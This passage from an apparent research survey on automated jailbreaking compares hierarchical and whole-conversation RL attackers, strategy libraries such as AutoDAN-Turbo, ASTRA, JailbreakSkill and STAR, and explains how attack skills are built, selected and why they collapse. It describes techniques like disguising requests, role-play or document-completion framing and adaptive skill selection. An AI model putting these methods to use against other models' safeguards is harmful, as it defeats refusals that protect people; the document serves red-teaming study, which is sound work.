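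Suppose a guide leads to an innocuous message and a harmless reply, each scored 0.05. The immediate reward is zero, but if the attacker can expect a reward of 0.80 from that point on, the guide's value is still 0.79. A guide that leads to a blunt request scored 0.90 and a refusal scored 0.05 has an immediate reward of −0.85. Even with the same expected later reward, its value would be −0.06.

The equation adds up harm over the conversation, whether or not that harm matches the intent. The high-level policy and its critic receive the intent σ, but LlamaGuard scores the reply without it, so an unsafe reply on another subject earns the same reward. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the target ends up writing about bullying, although the intent concerned a different harm.

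The low-level policy's reward is the same difference in harm scores, plus a term for how close the message is in meaning to the guide. The method divides this reward among the tokens by masking a token, recomputing the score and crediting the token with the drop. Masking one word changes little if another carries the same hostile meaning, so the method also masks pairs. It masks only the five tokens with the highest attention in LlamaGuard, which gives five single masks and ten pairs. A second value equation then passes credit back to earlier tokens in the same message.

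The target's original reply stays in place when a message is masked, and only the scores change. Credit therefore goes to the words that affect the scores, which may not be the words that influenced the target's reply. The turn-deletion test of He and colleagues comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but it requires another reply from the target for every turn it checks.

### What the hierarchy achieved

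Belaire and colleagues trained their attacker against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on requests from HarmBench, then tested it on held-out requests. They count an episode as a success if any reply within the turn limit is harmful, so their ASR@5 refers to five turns of one conversation rather than five separate attempts.

Each method was tested against a target that received only the latest message and against one that received the whole conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the hierarchical attacker succeeded on 75.2% of requests without the conversation history and 62.5% with it. The best of the seven baselines with the history was X-Teaming, a system of several cooperating models, at 41.0%. WildTeaming, which recombines known tactics, fell from 65.0% without the history to 10.3% with it. On GPT-5.4-mini, the hierarchical attacker was the only method that did better with the history (41.0%)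 than without it (35.0%). The best baseline with the history reached 20.0%.

With up to thirty turns, the success rates on HarmBench were 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 86.1% and 35.3% for the best baselines. Some of these figures are different in the appendix, including baseline entries that differ by ten points, so small gaps are unreliable. Successful attacks took 4.1 turns on average, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations.

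The paper also trained versions of the attacker with parts frozen or removed, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of five turns:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2 |
| Low level trained, high level frozen | 47.0 |
| High level trained, low level frozen | 40.7 |
| Low level only | 31.2 |
| No training | 2.1 |

The paper states that both frozen versions beat the baselines. Its main results contradict this, since WildTeaming scored 65.0% and X-Teaming 50.5% in the same setting.

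The best evidence for the hierarchy is the 44-point gap between the full system and the low level alone. But removing the high level removes both the guides and the only critic that takes later turns into account, since the low-level value equation stops at the end of the message. Either change could explain the gap. A single policy trained with a conversation-level critic and no guides would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

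The high-level policy comes in two variants. One chooses from ten fixed templates, eight personas and two generic follow-ups, and fills in topic words from the conversation. The other writes its own guide in fewer than 25 tokens. On the two Llama targets, with thirty turns, the results were close. The template variant was slightly ahead on HarmBench and 1.5 to 6 points behind on two other benchmarks. The gap was larger on GPT-4o, where written guides reached 55.0% and templates 43.5%.

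With templates, a person can see at once what the selector chose. Belaire and colleagues counted how often each template followed each of the others. The attacker often began by asking the target to clarify something, then moved to a range of personas, which shows that it didn't repeat one fixed sequence. The counts don't show whether the order contributed to the attacker's success. Belaire and colleagues could have tested that by using the same templates in random order.

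### Is a guide an option?

*Discovering Temporal Structure* treats a language model pursuing a goal described in words as an option, which has rules for starting and stopping. Such an option can start anywhere and ends when the model signals the end of its text. A guide fits this description as an option over the tokens of one message. If each exchange in the conversation counts as one step, a guide lasts only one step. The high-level policy produces a new guide every turn, and no part of the system learns when a guide has achieved its goal.

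The high-level policy doesn't receive its earlier guides either, because the state contains only the messages and replies. It has to infer its earlier plan from the transcript. It may still act consistently, since the transcript reflects much of the plan and the critic favours choices that help later in the conversation. But the system doesn't store any unit of behaviour that covers several turns.

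*SEMA* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, using an open-loop attacker that plans the whole conversation without taking the target's replies into account. This leaves fewer possibilities to explore in training. A multi-turn option would instead keep one purpose for several turns and adapt each message to the target's last reply, like the salesperson who keeps trying to learn the customer's budget.

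If an option o runs for k turns, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)],

where s′ is the conversation at the point where the option ends. With k = 1 this has the same form as the equation for guides. Longer options shorten the path that credit has to travel. With five-turn options, a success at the end of a twenty-turn conversation passes back through four choices instead of twenty. Each link relies on an estimate that may be wrong. A developer would also get a tactic that can be run and tested by itself. The drawback is that a selector committed to a failing tactic has to wait for it to end, so a poor stopping rule wastes turns.

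Stopping rules are hard to learn. *SEMA-Auto* trains an attacker to end the conversation once it has succeeded. With reward alone, the attacker made the same decision every time, so the method adds direct supervision that labels stopping as correct if the latest reply scores at least 0.9 for harmfulness and continuing as correct otherwise. Outside red teaming, *Grounded in Reality* (2025) used logs of past conversations to teach a model what to ask and when to stop. This raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model's stopping decisions from 0.16 to 0.93. Both systems learned when to end a conversation, which can be labeled from a score or a log. When to end a tactic partway through a conversation is harder to label, because no judge measures whether the groundwork is complete.

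A convincing test of multi-turn options would use one attacker and vary only how long it follows each guide, for instance one turn, three turns or a learned duration. Guides followed for longer should succeed more often on new intents with the same number of calls to the target. They should also do better than guides that change at random times.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why such controls are needed. It split five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts and found that turn limits, retries and the choice of judge substantially changed how the attacks ranked. With these fixed, the way an attack generated its messages explained most of the remaining variation, while the rules for revising a message or restarting a conversation brought moderate gains. Repeated sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that generate many strategies. A hierarchical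 attacker might therefore do well because it writes better messages or gets more tries, even if its strategies add nothing.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

TROJail uses a single policy, without guides or separate skills, to read the conversation and write the next message. The main reward is the harmfulness of the final reply. Xiong and colleagues add two smaller rewards for intermediate turns. One is the harmfulness of the current reply, or zero if the target refuses. The other is the similarity between the reply and the original intent, multiplied by t/T, where t is the current turn and T is the length of the conversation, so that later turns count for more. The method standardises these two rewards, sums them from the current turn to the end, and adds a tenth of the total to the advantage calculated from the final reply.

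The tests covered four open-weight targets and three benchmarks, and allowed three conversations of up to five turns per intent. TROJail's attack success rate averaged 86.2%, compared with 81.4% for plain GRPO, which uses only the final reward. The best baseline trained turn by turn reached 67.3%, so most of the improvement over earlier trained attackers came with the move to whole conversations. TROJail's two extra rewards added an average of 4.8 points, raising success from 65.4% to 77.8% on Gemma-2 but by only 0.2 points on Qwen2.5.

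The TROJail attacker seems to take advantage of longer conversations. It took more turns on harder intents, and its success rate kept rising beyond the five-turn limit used in training, levelling off at around seven or eight turns.

He et al. found a different ranking when they ran TROJail themselves. With one conversation per intent, it averaged 70.0% across three targets, slightly below plain GRPO at 72.4%. Their own method reached 85.0%. In successful conversations, their method shifts credit toward turns whose deletion makes the final reply less harmful, and in failed ones it puts more of the blame on turns that were too blunt or strayed from the intent. The test came from a competing group and used partly different targets, but it leaves the value of TROJail's extra rewards in doubt.

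The same credit signal can help a defender find the turn at which a target should have become cautious. He and colleagues trained a target on safer replies to both the final request and the earlier turns that had made it possible. This reduced the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 58.6% to 9.0%. Training on the final request alone reduced it to 9.6%, so including the earlier turns added little protection.

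Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, calculate credit separately for each turn. They compare a message's immediate reward with the immediate rewards at the same turn in other conversations, do the same for the total reward that follows it, and add the two results. A late message therefore gets no credit for earlier harm. Their attacker averaged 98.3% on TROJail's benchmarks and targets, compared with 86.2% for TROJail. However, they took TROJail's figure from the TROJail paper and used a newer, slightly larger attacker model, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

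Their attacker also succeeded early, getting its first harmful reply after 1.67 turns on average, compared with 3.06 for SEMA. The training reward counts harm at every turn, so an attacker that succeeds immediately can keep earning reward on later turns. Better credit assignment made the attacker more effective here, but most of its successes came after too few turns to involve a strategy for a whole conversation.

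### Does hierarchy beat TROJail?

Belaire and colleagues' hierarchical attacker and Xiong and colleagues' TROJail have not been compared directly. Neither paper includes the other's method as a baseline, and their main results measure different things because one paper allows a single conversation and the other allows three.

The closest available figures come from the tests by He and colleagues, who also used HarmBench requests, Llama-3.1-8B as the target and one conversation of up to five turns:

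| Attacker | Tested by | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Belaire and colleagues | 41.0 |
| Hierarchical attacker | Belaire and colleagues | 62.5 |
| X-Teaming | He and colleagues | 38.4 |
| TROJail | He and colleagues | 63.9 |
| Plain GRPO | He and colleagues | 71.5 |
| Credit by turn deletion | He and colleagues | 79.7 |

X-Teaming scored about the same in both papers, which suggests that the two tests were about equally hard. If so, the hierarchical attacker and TROJail perform about equally well, and plain GRPO, which uses neither guides nor intermediate rewards, outperforms both. However, the hierarchical attacker was scored by a guard model that looks for unsafe content in general, while TROJail and plain GRPO were scored by a classifier that checks for the requested harm. When Xiong and colleagues compared judges with GPT-4o, that classifier agreed with it on 82% to 95%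 of answers, and the guard model Llama-Guard-3 on 62% to 78%. The hierarchical attacker also had a larger underlying model, with eight billion parameters against three billion for TROJail and plain GRPO, so model size doesn't explain why it shows no advantage.

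## How are libraries of attack strategies built?

The attackers in the previous section keep what they learn in their weights, so a developer can't take out one tactic, read it and test it separately. A strategy library keeps tactics outside the attacker, usually as text. In most systems that build such a library, the attacker makes an attempt, a judge scores the reply, and a language model describes what changed between a worse attempt and a better one. The system stores this description and retrieves it for later attempts when it seems likely to help.

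### Learning from the difference between two attempts

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, defines a strategy as any text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. This definition needs no list of known tactics, so the library can start empty.

In a warm-up phase, the attacker works on 50 harmful requests without guidance. It makes up to 150 attempts at each and stops early if the score passes 8.5. The system logs every prompt, reply and score, then draws pairs of records from the log. If their scores differ, another model, the summariser, compares the two prompts. It writes a name and a short definition for whatever seems to explain the higher score, and keeps the better prompt as an example. The summariser's input also includes the existing entries and an instruction not to duplicate them.

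Each entry needs an index so that the system can find it later. AutoDAN-Turbo uses an embedding of the target's reply to the worse prompt. An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. If the target gives a similar refusal to a new request, the change that overcame the earlier refusal may work again. In the furniture shop, the manager would file each sales tactic under the objection it had overcome, such as "I have to measure the room first".

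To retrieve strategies, the system finds the 2k entries whose stored replies are closest to the latest reply, then keeps the k with the largest score gains. The attacker's instructions depend on those gains. If the largest is above 5 points, the attacker uses that strategy. If the best gains are between 2 and 5 points, it may combine or develop several. If all are below 2, it must avoid these strategies and try something else. The first attempt at each request uses no strategy, because there is no reply to compare yet.

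After the warm-up, AutoDAN-Turbo made five passes through the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark, adding entries to its library as it went. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and measured success in one more pass. With the stronger of two attacker models, the average success rate on eight targets was 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for the best of five baselines. The 74.3% improvement given in the abstract is the relative increase, and the difference is 24.6 percentage points.

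The system had already practised on the same 400 requests, so these rates don't measure how well it handles new ones. On a separate set of requests, Liu and colleagues report a drop of less than 4%.

Once the library was built, successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for two baselines that keep no library. These figures exclude the queries used to build the library, which could number as many as 300,000 (five passes over 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts each). A developer would have to reuse the library many times to save that many queries.

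The libraries were also small, with 21 to 73 strategies depending on the attacker model. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from published papers after 3,000 iterations had produced nothing new. The libraries grew by 12 to 14 entries, and success rates rose by 4 to 8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because its starting rate is 73.8%, while the main results give 83.8% for the same attacker and target. The other gains still suggest that discovery had stalled before it found tactics that people had already published.

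The summaries may be wrong. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, and the summariser infers which difference raised the score without testing each one separately. A wrong explanation may do the attacker little harm, since the entry also contains a working example, but it could lead a developer to fix the wrong weakness.

### Keeping failures as well as successes

AutoDAN-Turbo stores a strategy only when a score improves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, extract an entry from every attempt and sort the entries into three tiers by the judge's score, which runs from 1 to 10:

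- **Effective** (a score of 10): what worked and how to use it again.
- **Promising** (above 5 but below 10): what held the attempt back and how to improve it.
- **Ineffective** (5 or lower): why the attempt failed and what to avoid.

ASTRA indexes each entry by the harmful request instead of the target's reply. For a new request, it retrieves the three closest entries from each tier. The attacker can therefore use the library on the first attempt, before the target has replied. However, a tactic that would work for almost any request may stay filed under the one topic where the attacker found it.

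The library starts empty and grows during the test, with ten attempts per request. On HarmBench, ASTRA succeeded on an average of 80.6% of requests across eight targets, while the best of six baselines reached 60.0%. AutoDAN-Turbo was not among the baselines, so the evidence for ASTRA's design comes from versions with one part removed. The averages below cover five of the targets:

| Version of ASTRA | Average success rate (%) |
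|---|---|
| Complete | 71.9 |
| Without the ineffective tier | 65.4 |
| Without the promising tier | 65.3 |
| With pass/fail results instead of scores | 62.1 |
| With raw logs instead of extracted strategies | 61.7 |
| Without the effective tier | 58.6 |
| Without retrieval | 48.5 |

Records of failure add about 6.5 points, nearly as much as records of partial success. Without retrieval, the attacker starts afresh on each request and loses 23.4 points. Raw logs of earlier attempts recover 13.2 of these, more than half, and turning the logs into written strategies recovers the other 10.2. Success on two targets levelled off at around nine retrieved entries, so the attacker gains little from reading a large part of the library.

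Liu and colleagues assign each strategy to a tier based on the score of a single attempt, which is a weakness. A mediocre strategy enters the effective tier after one lucky attempt, and a good one may end up as a warning because the attacker worded it badly.

### Starting from published tactics

JailbreakSkill, the system built by Wen and colleagues, starts with a library of sixteen skills. They collected tactics from research papers, code repositories, websites and datasets, removed details specific to one topic or target, and wrote up each tactic as an instruction file. Six skills disguise the wording of a request, three turn it into a structured document for the target to complete, and seven place it in a different context, such as a story or a professional task. Five of the sixteen insert the request into a fixed template. For the other eleven, a small language model rewrites the request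 according to the skill's instructions.

To find out how much the skills overlap, Wen and colleagues ran each one once on every request in two benchmarks, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400), against eight targets, for sixteen combinations of target and benchmark. The skill with the best average succeeded on 42.1% of requests but failed on every request in one combination. Choosing the best skill for each combination in hindsight gives a success rate of 54.0%. At least one of the sixteen skills succeeded on 72.6% of requests.

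That 18.6-point difference is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because it compares one attempt per request with sixteen. Sixteen attempts with the best skill would also have solved more than 54.0%, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many. They found that an average of 7.1 skills per target on AdvBench and 10.8 on HarmBench solved at least one request that every other skill missed. This count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each skill had only one attempt per request and the others may have failed by chance.

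### Choosing which skill to try next

An attacker with sixteen skills and ten attempts has to decide which skills to try first. It could use the skill with the best record so far, but then it might never learn that a less tested skill is better. JailbreakSkill's selector uses an upper confidence bound, a score that adds a bonus for uncertainty to a skill's average result:

UCB = z̄ + β √(ln N / n)

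Here z̄ is the skill's average judge score on requests in the same risk category, n is the number of times the attacker has used the skill in that category, and N is the total number of attempts in that category across all skills. The constant β, which Wen and colleagues set to 0.45, controls the size of the bonus.

Suppose judge scores run from 0 to 1 and the attacker has tried two skills. Skill A has averaged 0.6 over 10 trials and skill B has averaged 0.4 over 2, so N is 12. Their scores are

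- A: 0.6 + 0.45 √(2.48 / 10) ≈ 0.82
- B: 0.4 + 0.45 √(2.48 / 2) ≈ 0.90

The selector tries B first, despite its lower average, because that average is still uncertain after only two trials. If B then gets a judge score of 0, its average falls to 0.27 and its UCB score to 0.68, and A leads again with 0.83. The bonus for a skill shrinks as the attacker uses it, so a poor skill soon drops in the ranking.

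The attacker first tries the skills it has never used in a category. For each request, it uses each skill at most once and stops at the first success. The selector updates its scores after every attempt, so later requests benefit from earlier ones.

Wen and colleagues compared this selector with random choice, using at most ten attempts per request:

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, UCB selector | 72.0% | 68.1% |
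| Success rate, random choice | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Average calls to the target, UCB selector | 4.14 | 4.63 |
| Average calls to the target, random choice | 5.98 | 6.24 |

The results for random choice come from shuffling the recorded outcomes of the single-skill runs. The selector scores 7 to 8 points higher than random choice and uses a quarter to a third fewer calls. Its success rate over both benchmarks, weighted by the number of requests, is about 70%, close to the 72.6% that all sixteen skills reach together. A better order could therefore add little, and most further gains would have to come from new skills.

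### Turning failures into new skills

JailbreakSkill looks for new skills after going through the whole benchmark. It groups the unsolved requests by risk category and first tries any skills already developed for other categories. If some remain unsolved, a language model reads the failed attempts and looks for a common cause. The target may have recognised the request and refused, the rewriting may have lost the original intent, or the prompt may have given the target too little context.

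Based on the diagnosis, the program refines an existing skill, combines two, or writes a new one. If two new skills in a row bring no improvement, it switches to refining or combining. It then tests the resulting skill on the unsolved requests in the category.

Wen and colleagues ran this stage on five targets. On AdvBench, the average success rate was 56.7% before this stage and 74.2% after it. On HarmBench, it went up from 54.5% to 67.9%. The lower rates are for ten attempts per request and the higher ones for thirty, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The paper doesn't include a run in which the original library gets twenty further attempts.

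The baselines give a rough idea of what twenty more attempts are worth. PAIR revises a prompt repeatedly in response to feedback, TAP extends this to a tree of alternative revisions, and ReNeLLM rewrites requests and nests them in scenarios. None of them keeps a library. Averaging Wen and colleagues' results over the same five targets gives these success rates:

| Method | AdvBench, 10 attempts (%) | AdvBench, 30 attempts (%) | HarmBench, 10 attempts (%) | HarmBench, 30 attempts (%) |
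|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7 | 74.2 | 54.5 | 67.9 |
| TAP | 62.8 | 75.1 | 39.8 | 51.1 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 63.5 |
| PAIR | 33.2 | 46.5 | 33.2 | 43.5 |

The three baselines gained between 10 and 18 points from the extra attempts alone, so JailbreakSkill's gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points are not unusual. Most of the baselines started lower and had more room to improve, but TAP started higher on AdvBench and still finished about level with JailbreakSkill. JailbreakSkill clearly leads TAP on HarmBench. The replies it obtained on AdvBench were also more harmful, averaging 0.86 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.77 for TAP.

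The best evidence for skill evolution comes from GPT-5.4. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against it rose 48.6 points, from 13.9% to 62.5%, while none of the three baselines gained more than about 16. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain a difference that large. On the other four targets, JailbreakSkill gained an average of 9.8 points on AdvBench and TAP gained 13.2. Evolution seems to have found something important against GPT-5.4 that the original library lacked, but little that ordinary search wouldn't have found against the other targets.

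JailbreakSkill keeps a new skill if it solves at least one request that was still unsolved, so a weak skill can pass by chance. A skill with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 unsolved requests has a 63% chance of solving at least one. If a later run uses the same selector, each of these weak skills will take up at least one attempt in every new risk category, because the selector picks untried skills first.

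Even a successful addition to the library may not be very new. Wen and colleagues' main example of a novel strategy presents a request as an unfinished document for the target to complete, but the initial library already contained three skills that ask the target to complete something structured. The new skill may exploit a different weakness, or it may be a variant of those three. In a separate experiment, only some of the evolved skills worked on other models.

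### Removing skills that stop working

If a library only grows, weak or outdated entries use up attempts that could go to useful ones. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MemoAttack, which keeps or removes skills based on their performance. A new skill starts as a candidate, becomes active after enough good results, and is retired if its performance declines. The attacker occasionally tests retired skills and can bring them back, but it eliminates those that keep failing. In the run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the pool of skills levelled off at about 128 even though the system kept proposing new ones.

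MemoAttack chooses among skills by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each skill from a distribution based on that skill's record, and favours skills with high draws. A new skill starts with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. After 6 successes in 10 trials, a skill's distribution has a mean of 0.58. After 1 success in 2 trials, another skill's distribution has a mean of 0.50 but is much wider, so the second skill would get the higher draw about 38% of the time. Thompson sampling therefore spreads attempts across skills, whereas a selector based on upper confidence bounds picks the same skill until its record changes.

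The system keeps two such records for each skill, one for progress towards compliance and one for complete success. Some skills often get past a refusal but rarely obtain a full answer, while others help only once the target has begun to cooperate. A single success rate would hide this difference. The final ranking also depends on how well a skill fits the current attempt and whether the attacker has just used it.

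Zhang and colleagues tested MemoAttack on 50 AdvBench requests for each of three targets, with up to 80 attempts per request. It succeeded in 147 of the 150 cases, compared with 122 for the best baseline. They then removed parts of the system and tested it on 72 requests against one target:

| Version of MemoAttack | Requests solved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71 |
| No new skills | 67 |
| No probation, retirement or elimination | 66 |
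| Random choice of skills | 61 |
| No memory | 59 |

When skills were chosen at random, the system solved only two more requests than it did without any memory, so in this test a library helped little without a way of choosing from it. The rules for promoting and removing skills account for five solved requests, a modest gain on a small sample. These rules address lucky entries more directly than ASTRA's tiers or JailbreakSkill's one-request rule, because a skill has to keep working to stay in regular use.

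### Recombining strategies inside a model

The systems described so far compare, revise and merge strategies as text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, represent them as directions in a language model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Adding a suitable vector to these numbers, called a steering vector, changes what the model writes. STAR uses this to produce new strategies in five steps:

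1. A language model lists 100 different strategies, called seeds, and paraphrases each one 100 times.
2. For each seed, training adjusts a random vector until adding it makes the model likely to write those paraphrases when asked for a strategy. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the 100 vectors differ most. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
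4. STAR creates a new vector by starting from the average of the seeds and adding a random amount of each component.
5. The model writes a strategy while the new vector steers it.

The formula for the fourth step is

v = μ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ,

where μ is the average vector and c₁ to cₖ are the components. Each weight wᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λᵢ, the variance of the seeds along that component. If sales tactics differed mainly in how hard they push and slightly in how much they mention price, most new tactics would vary a lot in pressure and only a little in talk of price. The new vectors therefore have about the same average and spread as the seeds.

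A second model turns each strategy into a prompt for a particular request. Liu and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on 500 generated strategies and 150 harmful requests, using Llama-2-7B as the target. They compared STAR with baselines on 100 other requests, letting each method use its five most effective strategies or prompts. On Llama-2-7B, STAR succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 45% for the best baseline, AutoDAN-Turbo. STAR also had the highest success rate on six other targets, although on five of them it led the best baseline by only one to seven percentage points.

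Selecting the five best makes all the methods look stronger. When Liu and colleagues drew prompts at random in a smaller test, STAR's average success rate on Llama-2-7B was 23%, compared with 14% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

Most of STAR's success seems to come from the model that writes the prompts. Without reinforcement learning, this model's success rate against Llama-2-7B was 30%, or 41% when it saw several successful examples. With reinforcement learning, it reached 75% using strategies drawn at random from STAR and 76% using strategies that GPT-4-Turbo wrote on request. Across all seven targets, STAR's random strategies averaged 75%, compared with 64% for GPT-4-Turbo's. However, the prompt writer had trained on strategies from STAR, which may have given STAR's strategies an advantage.

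### New strategies or new names?

Liu and colleagues measure diversity as the average distance between embeddings of strategy descriptions. For 500 strategies, the distance was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo, and a clustering algorithm found more than twice as many groups among STAR's strategies. In a separate comparison, STAR's descriptions were more varied than its seeds, scoring 0.50 against 0.35. Strategies from the same model without steering scored 0.16.

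STAR's components look less like basic building blocks. Once centred on their average, 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 independent directions, and STAR needed 98 components to account for 99% of the variation. The analysis therefore found almost no shared structure that would let a few components represent many strategies. Each seed seems to contribute its own direction. Some of these directions may reflect the vectors' random starting points, since random vectors in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

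The results with fewer seeds also suggest that recombination can't generate new kinds of strategy from a small set of seeds. If it could, variety should depend less on the number of seeds, but the average distance fell from 0.50 to 0.37 with 50 seeds and to 0.18 with 20, barely above the score for the unsteered model.

A diversity score based on the distance between descriptions can also be high for nonsense. Liu and colleagues publish one strategy that involves "lithifying" a directive and another that involves "micro-carving" processes. An embedding may well place garbled text like this far from ordinary descriptions, which would raise the diversity score without adding a usable idea. Steering a model with random combinations of vectors makes such text more likely.

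Liu and colleagues list six strategies they consider absent from the seeds. At least one closely resembles a seed, because it frames a request as a coding exercise and the paper's overview diagram shows code simulation as a seed. Another gives the target a creative role, which resembles ordinary role-play. Others, such as one built on a paradoxical choice, look less familiar. But a strategy missing from a list of 100 may still be well known elsewhere, and a new description doesn't show that the target has a new weakness.

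A more direct test would give the seeds and the recombined strategies to the same prompt writer, with the same number of attempts, and count the requests that only the recombined strategies solve. Wen and colleagues ran a first version of this when they counted the skills that solved at least one request all the others missed, though repeated attempts would be needed to rule out luck. With 20, 50 and 100 seeds, STAR's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 76%, 79% and 77%, while the measured diversity nearly tripled. The added variety didn't help the attacker on that target, but it might still matter on targets where the trained prompt writer succeeds less often.

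Optimising for success can reduce this variety. When Liu and colleagues passed STAR's strategies through a program that mutates them and keeps the most effective versions, the success rate rose from 77% to 79% on Llama-2-7B and from 83% to 87% on GPT-4-Turbo. The number of distinct clusters per 100 strategies fell from 67 to 43.

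## Why do attackers collapse onto a few strategies?

An attacker can lose variety in three ways. Its skills may become so alike that it doesn't matter which one it uses. Its selector may choose the same skill in every situation. Or, during training, it may drop other attacks in favour of whichever succeeds most often, so its attacks grow alike while their success rate rises. This last failure can happen even to an attacker with no separate skills. These failures need different repairs, since a better selector can't help if all the skills are the same.

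### Options that shrink or take over

Skills can become alike because a discriminator accepts trivial differences, as with the four greetings. Options can also lose their purpose through the rule that ends them. Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced the best-known method for learning options in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). The agent learns the policy inside each option and the rule for ending it together, by adjusting both towards a higher expected return. The ending rule depends on an advantage:

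A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Here Q(s, o) is the value of continuing option o in state s, and V(s) is the expected value over the options the selector might choose there. Training makes the option more likely to end in that state if the advantage is negative, and more likely to continue if it is positive.

Suppose a salesperson is trying to learn the customer's budget, an option worth 0.5, when talking about comfort would be worth 0.7. If the selector always picks the best option, V is 0.7. The budget option then has an advantage of −0.2, so training makes it more likely to end, and the comfort option has an advantage of 0, so training doesn't make it less likely to end. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the advantage is never positive with such a selector, so updates can only raise the probability of ending. Because value estimates shift during training, most options will look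 second best at some point. Their probability of ending therefore drifts towards 1, until every option lasts a single step.

The opposite can also happen, as in runs described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), where one option never ends and covers the entire task. Since a one-step option is equivalent to an action and an option that never ends is equivalent to a policy, the agent is back to ordinary reinforcement learning in either case.

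The underlying reason, according to *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), is that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so an agent trained only for return gains nothing from keeping longer options. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) makes them worth keeping by adding a deliberation cost, a penalty η for switching options. The agent then switches only when an alternative is better than the current option by more than η. With η = 0.1, the salesperson would still drop the budget option for an alternative worth 0.7, but not for one worth 0.55. With η = 0.3, the salesperson would keep it in both cases, and a high enough penalty produces the option that never ends.

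*When Do Options Help?* proves that an ending rule trained only on return cannot help. If the rule and the selector use the same value estimates, the agent behaves exactly as if it chose a new option at every step. If only the selector adds a bonus for uncertainty, then in the worst case the reward lost compared with the best choices grows in proportion to the number of steps. For an agent that chooses a new option at every step, that loss grows only with about the square root of the number of steps.

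None of the attackers described so far learns its options this way, so this is only a prediction for red teaming. It suggests that an attacker rewarded only for success won't keep tactics that last several turns, even if it starts with them. A developer who wants such tactics would have to reward persistence separately.

### A selector that always makes the same choice

The attacker in *SEMA-Auto*, which learns when to end a conversation, failed in a similar way when it learned this through reinforcement learning alone. In some runs it always continued to the turn limit, and in others it always stopped after one turn. This "decision collapse", as the paper calls it, happened within the first one or two updates and never reversed. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds went to opposite extremes, so the behavior an attacker settled on is weak evidence that it was the better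 choice.

One cause was that the untrained attacker was bad at deciding whether to stop or continue. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that satisfied the request but carried a disclaimer. Reversing the order of the two choices in its instructions moved the share of stops between 3.9% and 44%. Because the attacker barely distinguished refusal from compliance, an update meant for one case also changed its behaviour in the other. In one run, only the attack text was trained, with no training signal on the decision, but the decision still collapsed to the same extreme as before.

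Another cause is that GRPO can reward only choices that appear in the group it compares. Suppose a group has eight conversations, each with one decision about whether to stop, and the attacker stops 1% of the time. Only about 8% of groups will contain a stop. In the other 92%, a bonus for stopping correctly has no effect, because no conversation earns it. As stops become rarer, fewer groups contain one that GRPO can reward. A larger bonus doesn't help, and neither does a penalty for wasted turns if every conversation wastes the same number.

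The researchers also tried to balance the two choices with a penalty for unequal use, borrowed from mixture-of-experts models, which route inputs among several subnetworks. The attacker still ended at one extreme or the other. The direct supervision described earlier worked, after an initial round of fine-tuning on conversations with the correct decisions filled in. The paper measures the result by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on cases where the attacker should stop and cases where it should continue, so an attacker that always makes the same choice scores 0.5. This score was about 0.60 without supervision during reinforcement learning and 0.92 with the heaviest weight on it.

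The same failure occurs outside red teaming, according to the paper's review of related work. Some models trained to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly came to use one option almost exclusively. The AdaCoT model ended up always reasoning or never reasoning. In Thinkless, the number of long answers fell below ten within 120 updates. A third model, which chose between two modes, collapsed within 30 to 50 steps on a task of uniform difficulty, where neither mode had an accuracy advantage to learn from. Some agents that decide when to stop searching for information kept searching after they had enough evidence, while a study of tool use found models that stopped almost immediately, although they could still use the tools.

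A skill selector trained in the same way would probably be vulnerable to the same collapse and harder to repair, because a judge can tell from the target's last reply whether the attacker should stop, but not which of sixteen tactics it should have tried. The uncertainty bonus in Wen and colleagues' selector prevents this collapse by eventually making the selector retry neglected skills.

### Attacks that grow alike

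Earlier reports of collapse in red teaming are about the attacks themselves. The *SEMA-Auto* review cites a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues in which 78% of a trained attacker's test cases contained the same word, despite a penalty meant to prevent repetition.

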